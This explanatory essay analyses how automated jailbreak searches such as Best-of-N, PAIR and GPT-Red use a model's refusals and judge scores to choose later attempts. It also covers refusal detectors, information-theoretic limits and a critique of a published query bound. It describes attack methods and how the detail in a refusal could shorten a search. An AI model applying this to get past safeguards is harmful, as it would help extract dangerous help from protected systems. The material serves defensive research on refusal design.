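# Refusals as feedback for automated jailbreak searches

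## How an automated search uses a model's replies

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that release these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have withheld. People first found jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also written programs that make repeated attempts, using the replies to earlier attempts to choose later ones. This is called an iterative search, and each attempt sent to the target model is a query.

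Ordinary users usually want to know why a model refused, and a good explanation saves them time and annoyance. The same explanation might also help an automated jailbreak search. Whether it does depends on how the program uses the model's replies, and some very successful programs barely use them.

### What the attacker can see

As a safeguard beyond training, many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, say developers use these classifiers against certain kinds of offensive hacking and the spread of biological knowledge that could be used to make weapons as well as medicines. "Guardrail" is a broader term for any check around a model that can reject a request, an answer or an action by an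 AI agent (a model that does things through tools such as a browser or an email account). A refusal can therefore come from the model itself, which writes a new one each time, or from a check around the model, which can replace the reply with a stock message or an error.

Attackers differ in how much of a model they can see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input would change the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees the output and the scores the model gave to the possible words. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished output, as anyone with an ordinary account does. Nasr and colleagues call both of the lower levels "black-box", but from here on the term refers only to the lowest. Sabolić and colleagues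 assume an attacker who sees even less and learns only whether each query was blocked or allowed.

An attack is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of harmful goals it achieves within its budget of attempts. This rate counts goals rather than replies, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, so a search that collects 89 refusals and then one answer has fully succeeded on that goal. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p fixed at 1%, that chance reaches about 60% by the ninetieth attempt.

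A success rate therefore means little without its query budget. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, add that counting queries is also useful in practice because each one gives the system's operator another chance to notice the attacker and step in. The query count may well be a more sensitive measure of the effect of explaining refusals, since an explanation could halve the number of attempts needed without changing the final success rate.

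### The loop and the three uses of a reply

In outline, an iterative search repeats five steps: the program proposes an attempt, sends it, reads the reply, scores the reply and chooses the next attempt. It stops when the score indicates success or the budget runs out. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with three components: an attacker that writes the query, a target that answers it, and a judge that decides whether the answer achieves the goal. The judge is part of the attack. It is often another language model, and can even be an off-the-shelf safety classifier built for defence.

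A reply can determine whether the search stops, and it can help determine which earlier attempt to build on and what to change.

An applicant whose online form keeps being rejected can get different kinds of feedback. From "Rejected", they learn only that they need to try again. If their score rises from four to six out of ten, they have a reason to keep the newer draft. Only with a comment such as "The photograph is too dark" can they use the wording of the rejection to decide what to change.

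An automated search needs a yes or no to decide whether to stop and a number to rank its attempts. It can use the wording of a refusal only when working out what to change.

A search that uses only a judge's score may still be influenced by a refusal's wording, because the judge has read the reply. A judge might score a detailed refusal higher than a curt one, for example. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) had three small language models score replies with StrongREJECT, a published scheme that runs from 0 to 1 and considers whether a reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. A refusal should get 0, but the average score was 0.293 for generic refusals, 0.304 for specific ones and 0.302 for refusals that offered a safe alternative. The judges scored refusals far too high, but by about the same amount whatever the refusal contained.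 A search using those scores would therefore have gained almost nothing from the extra detail, though averages can hide differences between individual replies, and larger judges might behave differently.

### What each kind of search reads

The simplest method is repeated sampling, and its best-known form is Best-of-N. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) send randomly varied copies of one request until one draws a harmful answer or they reach the limit of N copies. A grader checks each reply only to decide whether to stop, so the replies don't influence how later copies are varied.

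This worked well on the models of the day. With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, the success rate was 89% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts gave a success rate of 41%, compared with 0.6% for a single plain request. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful attempt again, it drew a harmful answer only about one time in five, so a good part of the method's success comes from chance over many attempts.

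Papers disagree about how the success rate of a Best-of-N search grows with the number of attempts, N. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to this growth. Feng and colleagues derive one by assuming that the chance of success per attempt varies across goals according to a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). The share of goals still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is small when many goals have almost no chance per attempt. From 100 attempts per goal, their estimator predicted the success rate at 1,000 with a mean error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) denies that the measured rates follow a clean power law. The text of the refusals plays no part in any of these accounts, and an operator who replaced every explanation with a fixed message would not slow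 a Best-of-N search.

Score-guided search uses a bit more of the reply. The judge gives each reply a numerical score, and the program keeps the better-scoring attempts and varies them. Nasr and colleagues built one such search around a genetic algorithm, which generates new candidates from the more successful old ones. In another, they used the scores to train the attacking model.

Scores can guide a search only if they differ between attempts. If every refusal scores zero, the program has no basis for preferring one attempt over another until a reply at least partly complies.

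Other searches are run by a language model, and these do use the text of the reply. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced this pattern with PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. One language model, the attacker, writes an attempt, the target replies, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the attacker writes another, using the full history of earlier attempts, replies and scores in that conversation. The target receives each attempt without any of the earlier ones.

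PAIR needed few queries. It succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak safeguards, with an average of 10 queries per success, and on 48% against GPT-4, with about 24 queries per success. A method with full access to the model's weights, which Chao and colleagues ran for comparison, used about 256,000 queries per goal. Against better-defended models of the time, PAIR succeeded on only 4% of goals for Llama-2 and none for Claude 2.1.

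Part of PAIR's success with few queries must come from starting fresh conversations, much as in Best-of-N, rather than from reading replies. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate conversations per goal, each at most three attempts long, because they found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. A third of the 90 possible queries were therefore first attempts, with no earlier reply in the conversation to learn from, and later attempts had at most two refusals to learn from.

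PAIR's judge, however, answers only yes or no, and the loop ends at the first yes, so every score the attacker model receives is a no. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which uses a PAIR-style attacker with up to ten turns, makes the same observation. In such a loop, the score can trigger a stop but can't indicate which changes to try next. Any such guidance from the target must come from the text of its replies. If that text is also identical every time, the attacker has only its own list of failed attempts to reason from. The choice between a fixed and an explanatory refusal should therefore matter most in this design.

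More rounds do not necessarily help. Menon and Cheng ran PAIR for 20 iterations against three open models and got success rates of 17%, 31% and 60%. They suspect that many revised attempts stayed so close in meaning to the original request that they triggered the same safeguards. Their figures cannot show how many queries each success needed, because the runs went through all 20 iterations regardless of when an attempt succeeded. Their score deducts up to a fifth of the credit for a success as the number of queries grows, so PAIR lost the full fifth on all three models.

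The most recent kind of attacker learns permanently from the loop. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model of the same name, which the company trained against a population of defending models that were learning at the same time. The model is mainly used for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material such as a web page or an email so that an AI agent obeys them. Jailbreaks of refusals are a smaller part of its work. In the jailbreak training, a rubric measures how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the attacker's reward rises with that measure. Even a partial answer gets some reward, so the score gives the attacker much more information than a yes or no would. The score changes the attacker's weights as well as its next attempt, and GPT-Red can carry what it learns from one target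 to another.

GPT-Red also has more than black-box access to the defender. Its query tool can return the defender's full output, the likelihoods the defender gave to the words, and comments from judge models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's shorter public account, reports successful prompt injections in 84% of a set of scenarios unlike those in training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws.

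Wallace and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the value of feedback itself. They used a language model without special training as the attacker and gave it the same number of queries either as independent attempts, as in Best-of-N, or in sequence, with the results of earlier attempts in view. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries, so seeing earlier results helps even when the number of queries is equal. It is impossible to tell how much of that benefit comes from the defender's words, since the tool could return the words, the likelihoods and the judges' feedback together. The tasks were also about getting a model to break its operator's standing instructions, which is not quite the same as getting past a refusal of a harmful request.

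### Telling a refusal from an answer

Each of these searches has to recognise refusals, which is harder than it sounds. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 39 used a specified classifier, 35 used a language model as judge, 14 matched replies against a list of refusal phrases and 13 used people. The papers often combined these methods.

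Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases is free and instant. A reply counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases, so some failed attacks are counted as successes and some successful ones as failures. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news makes up a silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and tells the reader it isn't true. The reply contains no refusal phrase, so it is counted as a successful attack. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a model asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent wrote a warning to parents instead, and this was also counted as a success. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives two more kinds of reply that are wrongly counted as successes, which are refusals in unusual words, such as "I think it's illegal to do so", and noise, such as a row of hash marks.

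The list of 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues tested can also produce the opposite error. It includes "never" and "is not", so a fully compliant answer containing either would count as a refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) adds two rules to its own list of 30 phrases. It counts a block or error message from the provider as a refusal, and it never counts a reply of fewer than ten characters as a success. The second rule would catch a short row of hash marks, but neither rule would catch the detergent warning.

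Judges assess the meaning of a reply and make different mistakes from phrase lists. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one model agreed to explain how to build a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce. The reply contained no refusal and no help with the bomb, and the human annotator marked the attack as failed. That annotator found 48 successes in 1,040 replies. The phrase list missed 7 of them and added 27 false ones, while a GPT-4o judge with explicit criteria missed 9 and added 8. The labels come from one person, but the difference in false alarms is large.

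The worst evaluator in that comparison, OpenAI's moderation filter, scored each reply without seeing the request. It flagged as harmful 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator had not counted. The phrase list classified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The filter reacted to the mention of the dangerous thing, even in a sentence declining to help with it. A search that used this filter as its judge could have stopped at a refusal, counting it as a success. Naming the objectionable element in a refusal can therefore mislead a search with a poor judge, though it can also guide a search with a better one. Some defences deliberately cause similar errors.

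Phrase lists also have trouble with specific refusals, though the pattern is less clear. In tests by Davis and colleagues, a list misread about 12% of specific refusals as successes, compared with 6% of generic ones. It misread none of the refusals that offered a safe alternative, so detail alone can't fully explain the errors.

The chance of a false success grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a real one does, so small error rates matter in a long search. If its errors are independent, a detector that mistakes one refusal in a hundred for an answer will stop about 60% of searches on a false success by the ninetieth refusal. Hughes and colleagues added further stopping checks for this reason and then reviewed every flagged reply by hand. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues chose a judge that wrongly passed only 7% of failed attempts, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.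 A phrase list in the same comparison wrongly passed 23% of failed attempts.

The choice of judge can greatly change published success rates. One of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested had a success rate of 96.0% by phrase list and 2.7% by a language-model judge. They also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a hundred times each. Every request succeeded at least once by phrase list, but only half did by the judge. Davis and colleagues ran PAIR with three different judge models in the loop and got success rates of 8%, 68% and 84%. The judge both steered the search and scored the results, so worse searching and worse scoring both contribute to the spread. Success rates from different judges are hardly comparable, and a difference of ten or twenty points between a fixed and an explanatory refusal would be meaningless unless both were tested with the same judge.

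### How much a refusal can give away

Refusals vary a lot in what they contain. In a harmless example, a cook asks a recipe assistant for a carrot cake with walnuts, but the assistant is for a school kitchen that bans nuts.

The assistant could reply "I can't help with that." If it gives this message whatever the reason for declining, it is using a fixed refusal, and the cook learns only that the request failed. It could give the category of the problem: "I can't help with that because of a food-safety concern." The problem could still be nuts, raw egg, or the storage temperature of the icing. The assistant could also state the rule: "This kitchen does not serve dishes that contain nuts." Or it could name the element: "I can't give you this recipe because it includes walnuts." The last three replies are explanatory refusals because they tell the cook something about why the assistant declined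 this request.

A refusal that reveals the rule helps in a different way from one that reveals the element that broke it. Knowing the rule lets a cook check any future recipe, including one with almonds, but the cook must still find the offending ingredient in this one. A cook who knows only the ingredient can fix this recipe at once but may break the same rule with the next.

Davis and colleagues divide refusals more coarsely, into generic refusals, specific refusals and refusals with a safe alternative. An assistant can offer an alternative without explaining why it refused. For example, it can offer a recipe for plain carrot cake without mentioning nuts, although a cook who compares it with the recipe they asked for will probably guess that nuts were the reason.

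Designers of guardrails have begun to treat the amount of detail in a refusal as something to tune. *FORK* (2026) sets the goal of reducing attack success while also "enabling safe recovery after rejection, and limiting disclosure", and it does not count broad rejection as a successful defence. Helping users recover conflicts with limiting disclosure, because a refusal that identifies the problem helps a legitimate user fix the request on the next try and also saves attempts for an automated search that can read it.

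## What theory says an explanation is worth to the attacker

The number of attempts an explanation saves depends on how many the search would have needed without it. Suppose a request has 16 features that the sender can remove, and exactly one of them triggers a refusal. The assistant has just refused the full request, and the sender wants to find out which feature was responsible.

If the assistant gives a fixed refusal, the sender could remove one feature at a time, putting each back before trying the next. The feature causing the refusal is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, and if the first 15 tests don't find it, it must be the sixteenth, so the average is (1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15)/16, or about 8.4 tests. Removing half the features at once is quicker. If the assistant then accepts the request, the cause is among the eight features removed, and otherwise it is among the eight still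 there. Each test halves the number of candidates, so four tests always find it.

Suppose the features fall into four equal categories and the refusal identifies the category. Four candidates remain, and the attacker can find the right one with two tests. If the refusal identifies the feature itself, the attacker needs no tests.

If a request has 16 features, a refusal that names the one that triggered it saves four tests for a sender who would have searched by halving the set, and 8.4 on average for one who would have tested the features one by one. The difference grows quickly with the size of the request. With 1,024 features, halving takes ten tests and going one by one takes about 512. Halving isn't always possible, because a request that loses half its content may no longer ask for the same thing. An explanation therefore saves the most tests in searches that have to make small changes.

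### When the example breaks down

The example assumes that the refusal has a single cause, that the sender can remove any feature at will and that the assistant answers consistently. Each of these assumptions may fail in practice.

If two features each trigger a refusal, removing only one of them never works, because the other is still there. Finding several culprits by testing many items together is called group testing. Robert Dorfman proposed it in the 1940s, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis, because a laboratory could mix blood from many men and clear them all with one negative result (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) gives an upper bound of K⌈log₂ N⌉ tests for finding K culprits among N items by repeated halving (the brackets mean rounding up). For three culprits among 16 features, that is 12 tests.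 If every refusal identified one of the remaining culprits, the sender would know all three after three refusals.

Sometimes the sender can't remove the part of a message that triggered the refusal. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) studied spammers who test messages against a filter. They assign a cost to changing each feature of a message, and the cost is infinite for a feature the spammer can't do without. Similarly, a cook who wants a carrot cake can't leave out the carrots, so a refusal that names them is specific and true but doesn't help the cook get the cake.

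An explanation shortens the search only if it reveals something that the attacker didn't know and can change. The explanations in many refusals of harmful requests probably don't do this. If the stated reason is that the request is for help with a weapon, the attacker already knew that and doesn't want to change it.

### Why explanations matter most against a strict filter

Information theory measures what a reply reveals in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share p of attempts pass, learning whether an attempt was blocked or allowed gives, on average,

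h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity is called the entropy of the reply. It is highest when half the attempts pass and falls towards zero when nearly all of them fail. Aldridge and colleagues make the same point about syphilis, which was so rare that nearly every individual test came back negative and taught the doctors very little.

The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, discusses how language models learn. It compares being told only whether a guess is right with being told the right answer, which gives −log₂ p bits at a pass rate of p. A model that has to complete "The sky is" could guess "halcyon", then "serendipity", and so on through perhaps 100,000 words, learning each time only that the guess is wrong. Or it could be told that the answer is "blue". The two kinds of feedback are equally informative at a pass rate of 50%, but at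 low pass rates being told the answer is far more informative.

| Share of attempts that pass | Average bits from "blocked" or "allowed" | Bits from learning the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |

The average information per reply, though small, overstates what the attacker learns from a typical reply. At a pass rate of 1%, most of the information comes from the rare successes. A single refusal gives about 0.014 bits, so it takes 69 refusals to add up to one bit.

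The same arithmetic explains the two speeds in the 16-feature example. Removing half the features succeeds half the time, so each test yields one bit, and four bits are enough to identify one feature out of 16. Removing a single feature succeeds one time in 16, so the first test yields only about 0.34 bits.

A strict filter therefore leaves a search with very little to learn from, unless the search can find queries whose outcome is less certain. Operators with the strictest filters have the most to lose by explaining their refusals, because an explanation is just as informative when attempts rarely pass. A refusal that gives one of four equally likely categories reveals two bits. That is as much information as two bare replies from a filter that passes half of all attempts, or about 175 from one that passes 0.1%.

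Bare replies are even less informative when the answers are inconsistent. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) shows that if each answer is wrong with probability q, the minimum number of tests rises by a factor of 1/(1 − h(q)). The factor is about 1.9 when one answer in ten is wrong and 3.6 when one in five is. Hughes and colleagues sent successful attempts again and found that chatbots can be less consistent than that.

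Counting bits can also mislead, because some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, discusses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. A language model may get a single pass or fail after writing hundreds of thousands of words, yet it can improve noticeably in as few as ten training steps. The essay attributes this to those few bits being entirely about the goal, while training on next-word prediction supplies many more bits that are mostly about other things. It adds that this works only when the model is already close to succeeding.

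Something similar should hold for refusals. A long refusal with a policy statement and a helpline number contains a lot of information, but a search can use hardly any of it. An attacking model that can already list the usual reasons for refusing may need only a small hint to identify which one applies.

### A proposed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula that would turn this reasoning into a minimum number of queries for any attack. They call the thing the attacker wants to know the target, T, and whatever each reply shows the signal, Z. The bits leaked per query are the mutual information between the two, which is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about T. According to their theorem, an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least

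N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that a single query can leak. For an error rate of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so replies that leak a tenth of a bit would mean at least 66 queries.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, presents the result as a way for operators to measure how much information their replies leak and limit the number of queries accordingly. If the formula were right, it would help determine how much a refusal can safely explain.

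A coin toss shows that the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the target is the result of a fair toss and the reply reveals it. Each query leaks one bit, and a single query identifies the result without error. But the formula requires at least 6.6 queries for an error rate of 1%, and about ten for 0.1%.

Even when replies are unreliable, an attack can need fewer queries than the formula requires. If each reply gives the right result 90% of the time, independently of the others, it leaks about 0.53 bits, and the formula requires 12.5 queries for an error rate of 1%. But the majority of five replies is wrong only 0.9% of the time. The logarithm still has a basis, because repeating an unreliable query makes the error shrink exponentially, so the number of repeats needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

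The mistake is in one step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin begin with Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no target, it implies that the leaked information must at least cover the difference between the uncertainty at the start, H(T), and the uncertainty that an error rate of ε allows at the end:

N × I ≥ H(T) − h(ε)

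For the coin at 1% error, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.08, or 0.92, so one query is enough. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly observe that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), but they wrongly conclude from this that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). Replacing h(ε) with log₂(1/ε) gives a minimum of 1 − 6.6, which is negative and so doesn't rule out any number of queries.

Their version for targets with many possible values survives. If the target is one of K equally likely values, the minimum is

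N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

For the 16 features, with one bit per test and a 1% error rate, this formula gives a minimum of 2.96, so the attacker needs at least three tests. This is consistent with the four that halving takes. The simpler formula follows from this one only if K is large enough, which at a 1% error rate means at least 211 values.

That condition easily holds when the target is a hidden text, such as the standing instructions an operator gives its model. The simpler formula then gives a valid minimum, but one that is far too low. A text with 100 bits of uncertainty takes at least 98 queries at one bit each, while the simpler formula gives 6.6, because the number of possible texts matters much more than the error rate. For continuous targets, Kaneko and Baldwin keep the required precision fixed, so their minimum approaches a constant as ε shrinks, but they treat it as though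 it grew like log₂(1/ε).

The surviving version assumes that replies are independent draws from the same distribution once the target is fixed, as Kaneko and Baldwin state in the paper's NeurIPS conference version. A search that chooses its queries based on earlier replies doesn't meet this condition and can go below the minimum.

Suppose a key is in one of 16 cupboards, each with 16 drawers, and opening a cupboard shows which drawer the key is in, if it is there. At the start, opening a cupboard leaks about 0.6 bits on average, and asking which half of the cupboards contains the key leaks one bit. Five queries are enough to find the key, because four halving questions identify the cupboard and opening it reveals the drawer. With I equal to 1, the formula gives a minimum of 6.9 queries, which is too high because the last query leaks four bits once the earlier ones have identified the cupboard.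 Likewise, a refusal that gives an attacker little information at the start of a search may reveal everything the attacker still needs near the end.

Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sudden drop in the number of queries an attack needs, from about 1/ε when replies leak almost nothing to about log(1/ε) once they leak a little. Their formula doesn't show this drop, since doubling the leak always halves the minimum number of queries. The query counts they measured in experiments don't depend on the proof.

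### Knowing the rule and finding a way past it

We would learn little about jailbreaks even from a correct version of the theorem. Kaneko and Baldwin treat jailbreak success as a yes-or-no flag, and when the target has only two possible values, the formula that still holds gives a minimum below zero.

An attacker can also identify a hidden fact without finding an input that works. For example, knowing for certain that an attempt failed doesn't produce a jailbreak. The theorem doesn't include the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success, even when the result of every attempt is known with certainty.

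The gap can also help the attacker. In the recipe example, removing eight ingredients gets the request accepted half the time, before the cook knows which one was the problem. If the request is accepted and the cook doesn't mind losing the other seven, the cook can stop searching.

Nelson and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for filters whose blocked inputs or allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. For the most natural measures of the size of a change, an attacker can find an allowed input that is close to the smallest possible change using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Mapping the filter's whole boundary can take exponentially many. The attacker in their proofs learns only whether the filter blocked each query.

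Their attacker has advantages that a jailbreak search lacks. The filter is fixed and consistent, the attacker knows which features it looks at, and the features are numbers that the attacker can set to any value. Language is harder to break into features like these. But the result shows that keeping a rule secret doesn't necessarily protect it, since an attacker may get past the rule without working out what it is.

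### What written feedback adds

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study how fast an agent can learn from written comments, a setting closer to explanatory refusals. In their model, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a comment on it. Each action also earns a reward, but the agent never sees it. The agent doesn't know the true description of the problem, so it keeps a set of possible descriptions, called hypotheses, and narrows the set as comments come in.

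Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can work out which actions any given hypothesis would reward and can judge whether a hypothesis is consistent with a comment. They also assume that the comments are unbiased, so that on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one. For a jailbreak search, these assumptions describe an attacker that could tell which requests would pass if it knew the rule, can discard the rules that a refusal contradicts, and receives explanations that are true on average.

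The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard a problem is. It is the length of the longest series of actions in which, for each action, two hypotheses fit the comments on all the earlier actions but disagree about this one's reward. A small dimension means that a few comments are enough to show which actions are good.

The main example is a hidden solution with L steps, each chosen from S options, like a combination lock. The table shows how the dimension grows under different kinds of feedback and gives its value for a lock with four ten-digit dials, leaving out constant factors.

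| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Growth of the dimension | Four dials, ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Only that something is wrong | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 40 |
| The correction of the first mistake | L | 4 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

A fixed refusal corresponds to the first row, and a refusal that names the objectionable element is close to the second. The improvement from the first to the second is exponential in the number of steps. In another of their examples, the agent has to guess a string of L zeros and ones. The difficulty is 2^L if the agent learns only whether the whole string is right, and 1 if it gets a comment on each digit. For 20 digits, the comments reduce the difficulty from about a million to 1.

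In the recipe example, by contrast, naming the feature saved at most a few tests over halving, because even a bare reply reveals partial progress. A cook who takes out half the ingredients learns which half contains the culprit. With the combination lock, someone who sets three of the four dials correctly gets no sign of progress, because the lock stays shut until all four are right. The first guess has one chance in 10,000 of opening it and yields about 0.0015 bits of information, so the lock is an extreme case of a strict filter.

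Real safeguards could resemble either example. If one removable phrase triggers a refusal, an attacker can find it fairly quickly from bare replies. If an attempt must pass several checks at once and a fixed refusal hides which of them blocked it, the system is more like a lock, and an explanation could save the attacker a great many attempts.

Xu and colleagues also prove that comments are no harder to learn from than rewards, provided the agent can use the comments to tell when two hypotheses imply different rewards. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a method for training language models on written critiques, uses this result and compares learning only from right-or-wrong feedback to looking for a needle in a haystack. An explanatory refusal meets the condition because it still shows that the request failed. An ideal attacker could ignore the explanation and be no worse off than with a fixed refusal.

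An attacker learns little from a vague reason. If an assistant describes every request it declines as "against policy", the attacker learns only that the attempt failed, as with a fixed refusal. Xu and colleagues show that the dimension becomes infinite when the feedback is random text unrelated to the reward. Adding random text to a refusal wouldn't have this effect if the attacker could still recognise it as a refusal.

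Occasional mistakes in the reasons given for refusals do no lasting harm to the result as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But if the true hypothesis can fit the comments worse than the best alternative by an average of up to Δ, the guarantee worsens by an amount proportional to √Δ on every attempt, so further attempts don't make up for it. Xu and colleagues leave deliberately misleading feedback as an open problem.

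The 16-feature example gives a rough idea of how many tests one false reason could add. If the refusal names the wrong feature, the sender removes it, gets another refusal and knows that the reason was false. Four more tests are enough to search the remaining 15 features, so the false reason has added one test. A false category can add more. A trusting sender might spend three tests searching the wrong four features before noticing, and then need up to four more for the other 12. A wary sender would remove all four at once and learn from a single test that the category was false. In each case the sender recovers because the assistant is still honest about whether it refused, which is why some defences falsify that signal too.

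Language models also fall short of the ideal learner in the theory. Xu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it received comments on its moves but never saw its score. The model generally scored lower when asked only for its next move, given the history so far, than when it used HELiX, a method in which it proposes several hypotheses and compares moves under all of them. HELiX used about four times as much text. Xu and colleagues suspect that the simpler approach has no guarantee of learning efficiently, because it acts on one plausible hypothesis at a time and may never test the others. PAIR's attacker similarly writes one new attempt at a time from the history of its failures, so it may get much less out of an explanation than the theory allows.

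## Experiments that change how much the attacker sees

The theory predicts that a search needs fewer queries when each reply contains more information. Researchers can test this by keeping an attack the same and changing only the information it receives. Kaneko and Baldwin changed how much of the target's output the attacker could see, and a paper from October 2026 changed what information the attacker kept about its failed attempts.

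### Answer text, probabilities and reasoning

Alongside their theorem, Kaneko and Baldwin report attacks on seven models, with three goals. One was an ordinary jailbreak. Another was to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model. The third, called relearning, was to recover a Wikibooks article from its title alone after they had made the model forget it. The models were three sizes of OLMo 2, two versions of Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-4o-mini, which the paper labels "GPT-4" although it is a cheaper and weaker model. Each search could send at most 2,000 queries.

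The attacker always saw the answer text. In some runs it also saw the probabilities the model gave each piece of text, the reasoning the model wrote before answering, or both. With the answer text alone, attacks needed about a thousand queries. Adding the probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and adding the reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

These are round figures, and the paper reports them inconsistently. Its results section says that showing both extras reduces the number of queries roughly tenfold, while its conclusion says ten to a hundred times. The figure for answer text alone may also be too low, because the number of queries needed is unknown for any search that stopped at 2,000 without succeeding.

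Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated bits per reply, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line for each model. A slope of −1 means doubling the bits per reply halves the number of queries, and a slope of 0 means the number of queries doesn't change with the bits per reply. They did this for two adaptive attacks, which use earlier replies to choose later queries, and for a non-adaptive one, which keeps rewording the request without using the replies.

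| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, non-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| gpt-4o-mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

The non-adaptive slopes are a useful check. Showing more to an attacker that ignores it shouldn't help, and it didn't help much.

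Kaneko and Baldwin state that none of the slopes for the adaptive attacks differs significantly from −1 (p < 0.05). But their table gives p = 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, so this is wrong for one of the seven models. This is weak evidence against the pattern, since that slope is only 0.03 away from −1, and seven independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 30% of the time. A larger worry is that the slopes depend on how Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the bits.

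The extra signals helped the two adaptive attacks in different ways. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) chooses each change by comparing how likely the model is to accept or refuse. Without access to these probabilities, it has to estimate them from samples of the model's output, so part of the saving probably comes from skipping this step. PAIR's attacking model received the target's refusals in every run, plus the reasoning or an average of the probabilities in the runs that disclosed them.

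### What the bits measure

To estimate the bits per reply, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a network to tell whether a reply and an outcome belonged together. The better the network does this, the more the reply must reveal about the outcome. They built it on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained it with three formulas, each of which should give a value no higher than the true one. They kept the highest result. Kaneko and Baldwin call this a conservative choice, but estimates from limited data can be too high, and keeping the highest makes an overestimate more likely. They also warn that the estimates are approximations.

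According to the paper, showing the reasoning or the probabilities adds about half a bit per query. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query, that half bit reduces the number of queries tenfold only if the answer text alone leaks about 0.06 bits, and a hundredfold only if it leaks about 0.005 bits.

The extra half bit is problematic for jailbreaks, where a filter classifies each answer as a success or a failure. If the filter uses only the answer text, that text already determines the outcome, and no other signal can add information about it. The measured bits can still rise, either because a richer signal makes the outcome easier for the network to recognise or because the share of successful attempts has changed. Probabilities do give an attacker new information, such as how close a refused attempt came to acceptance, which helps with the next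 attempt.

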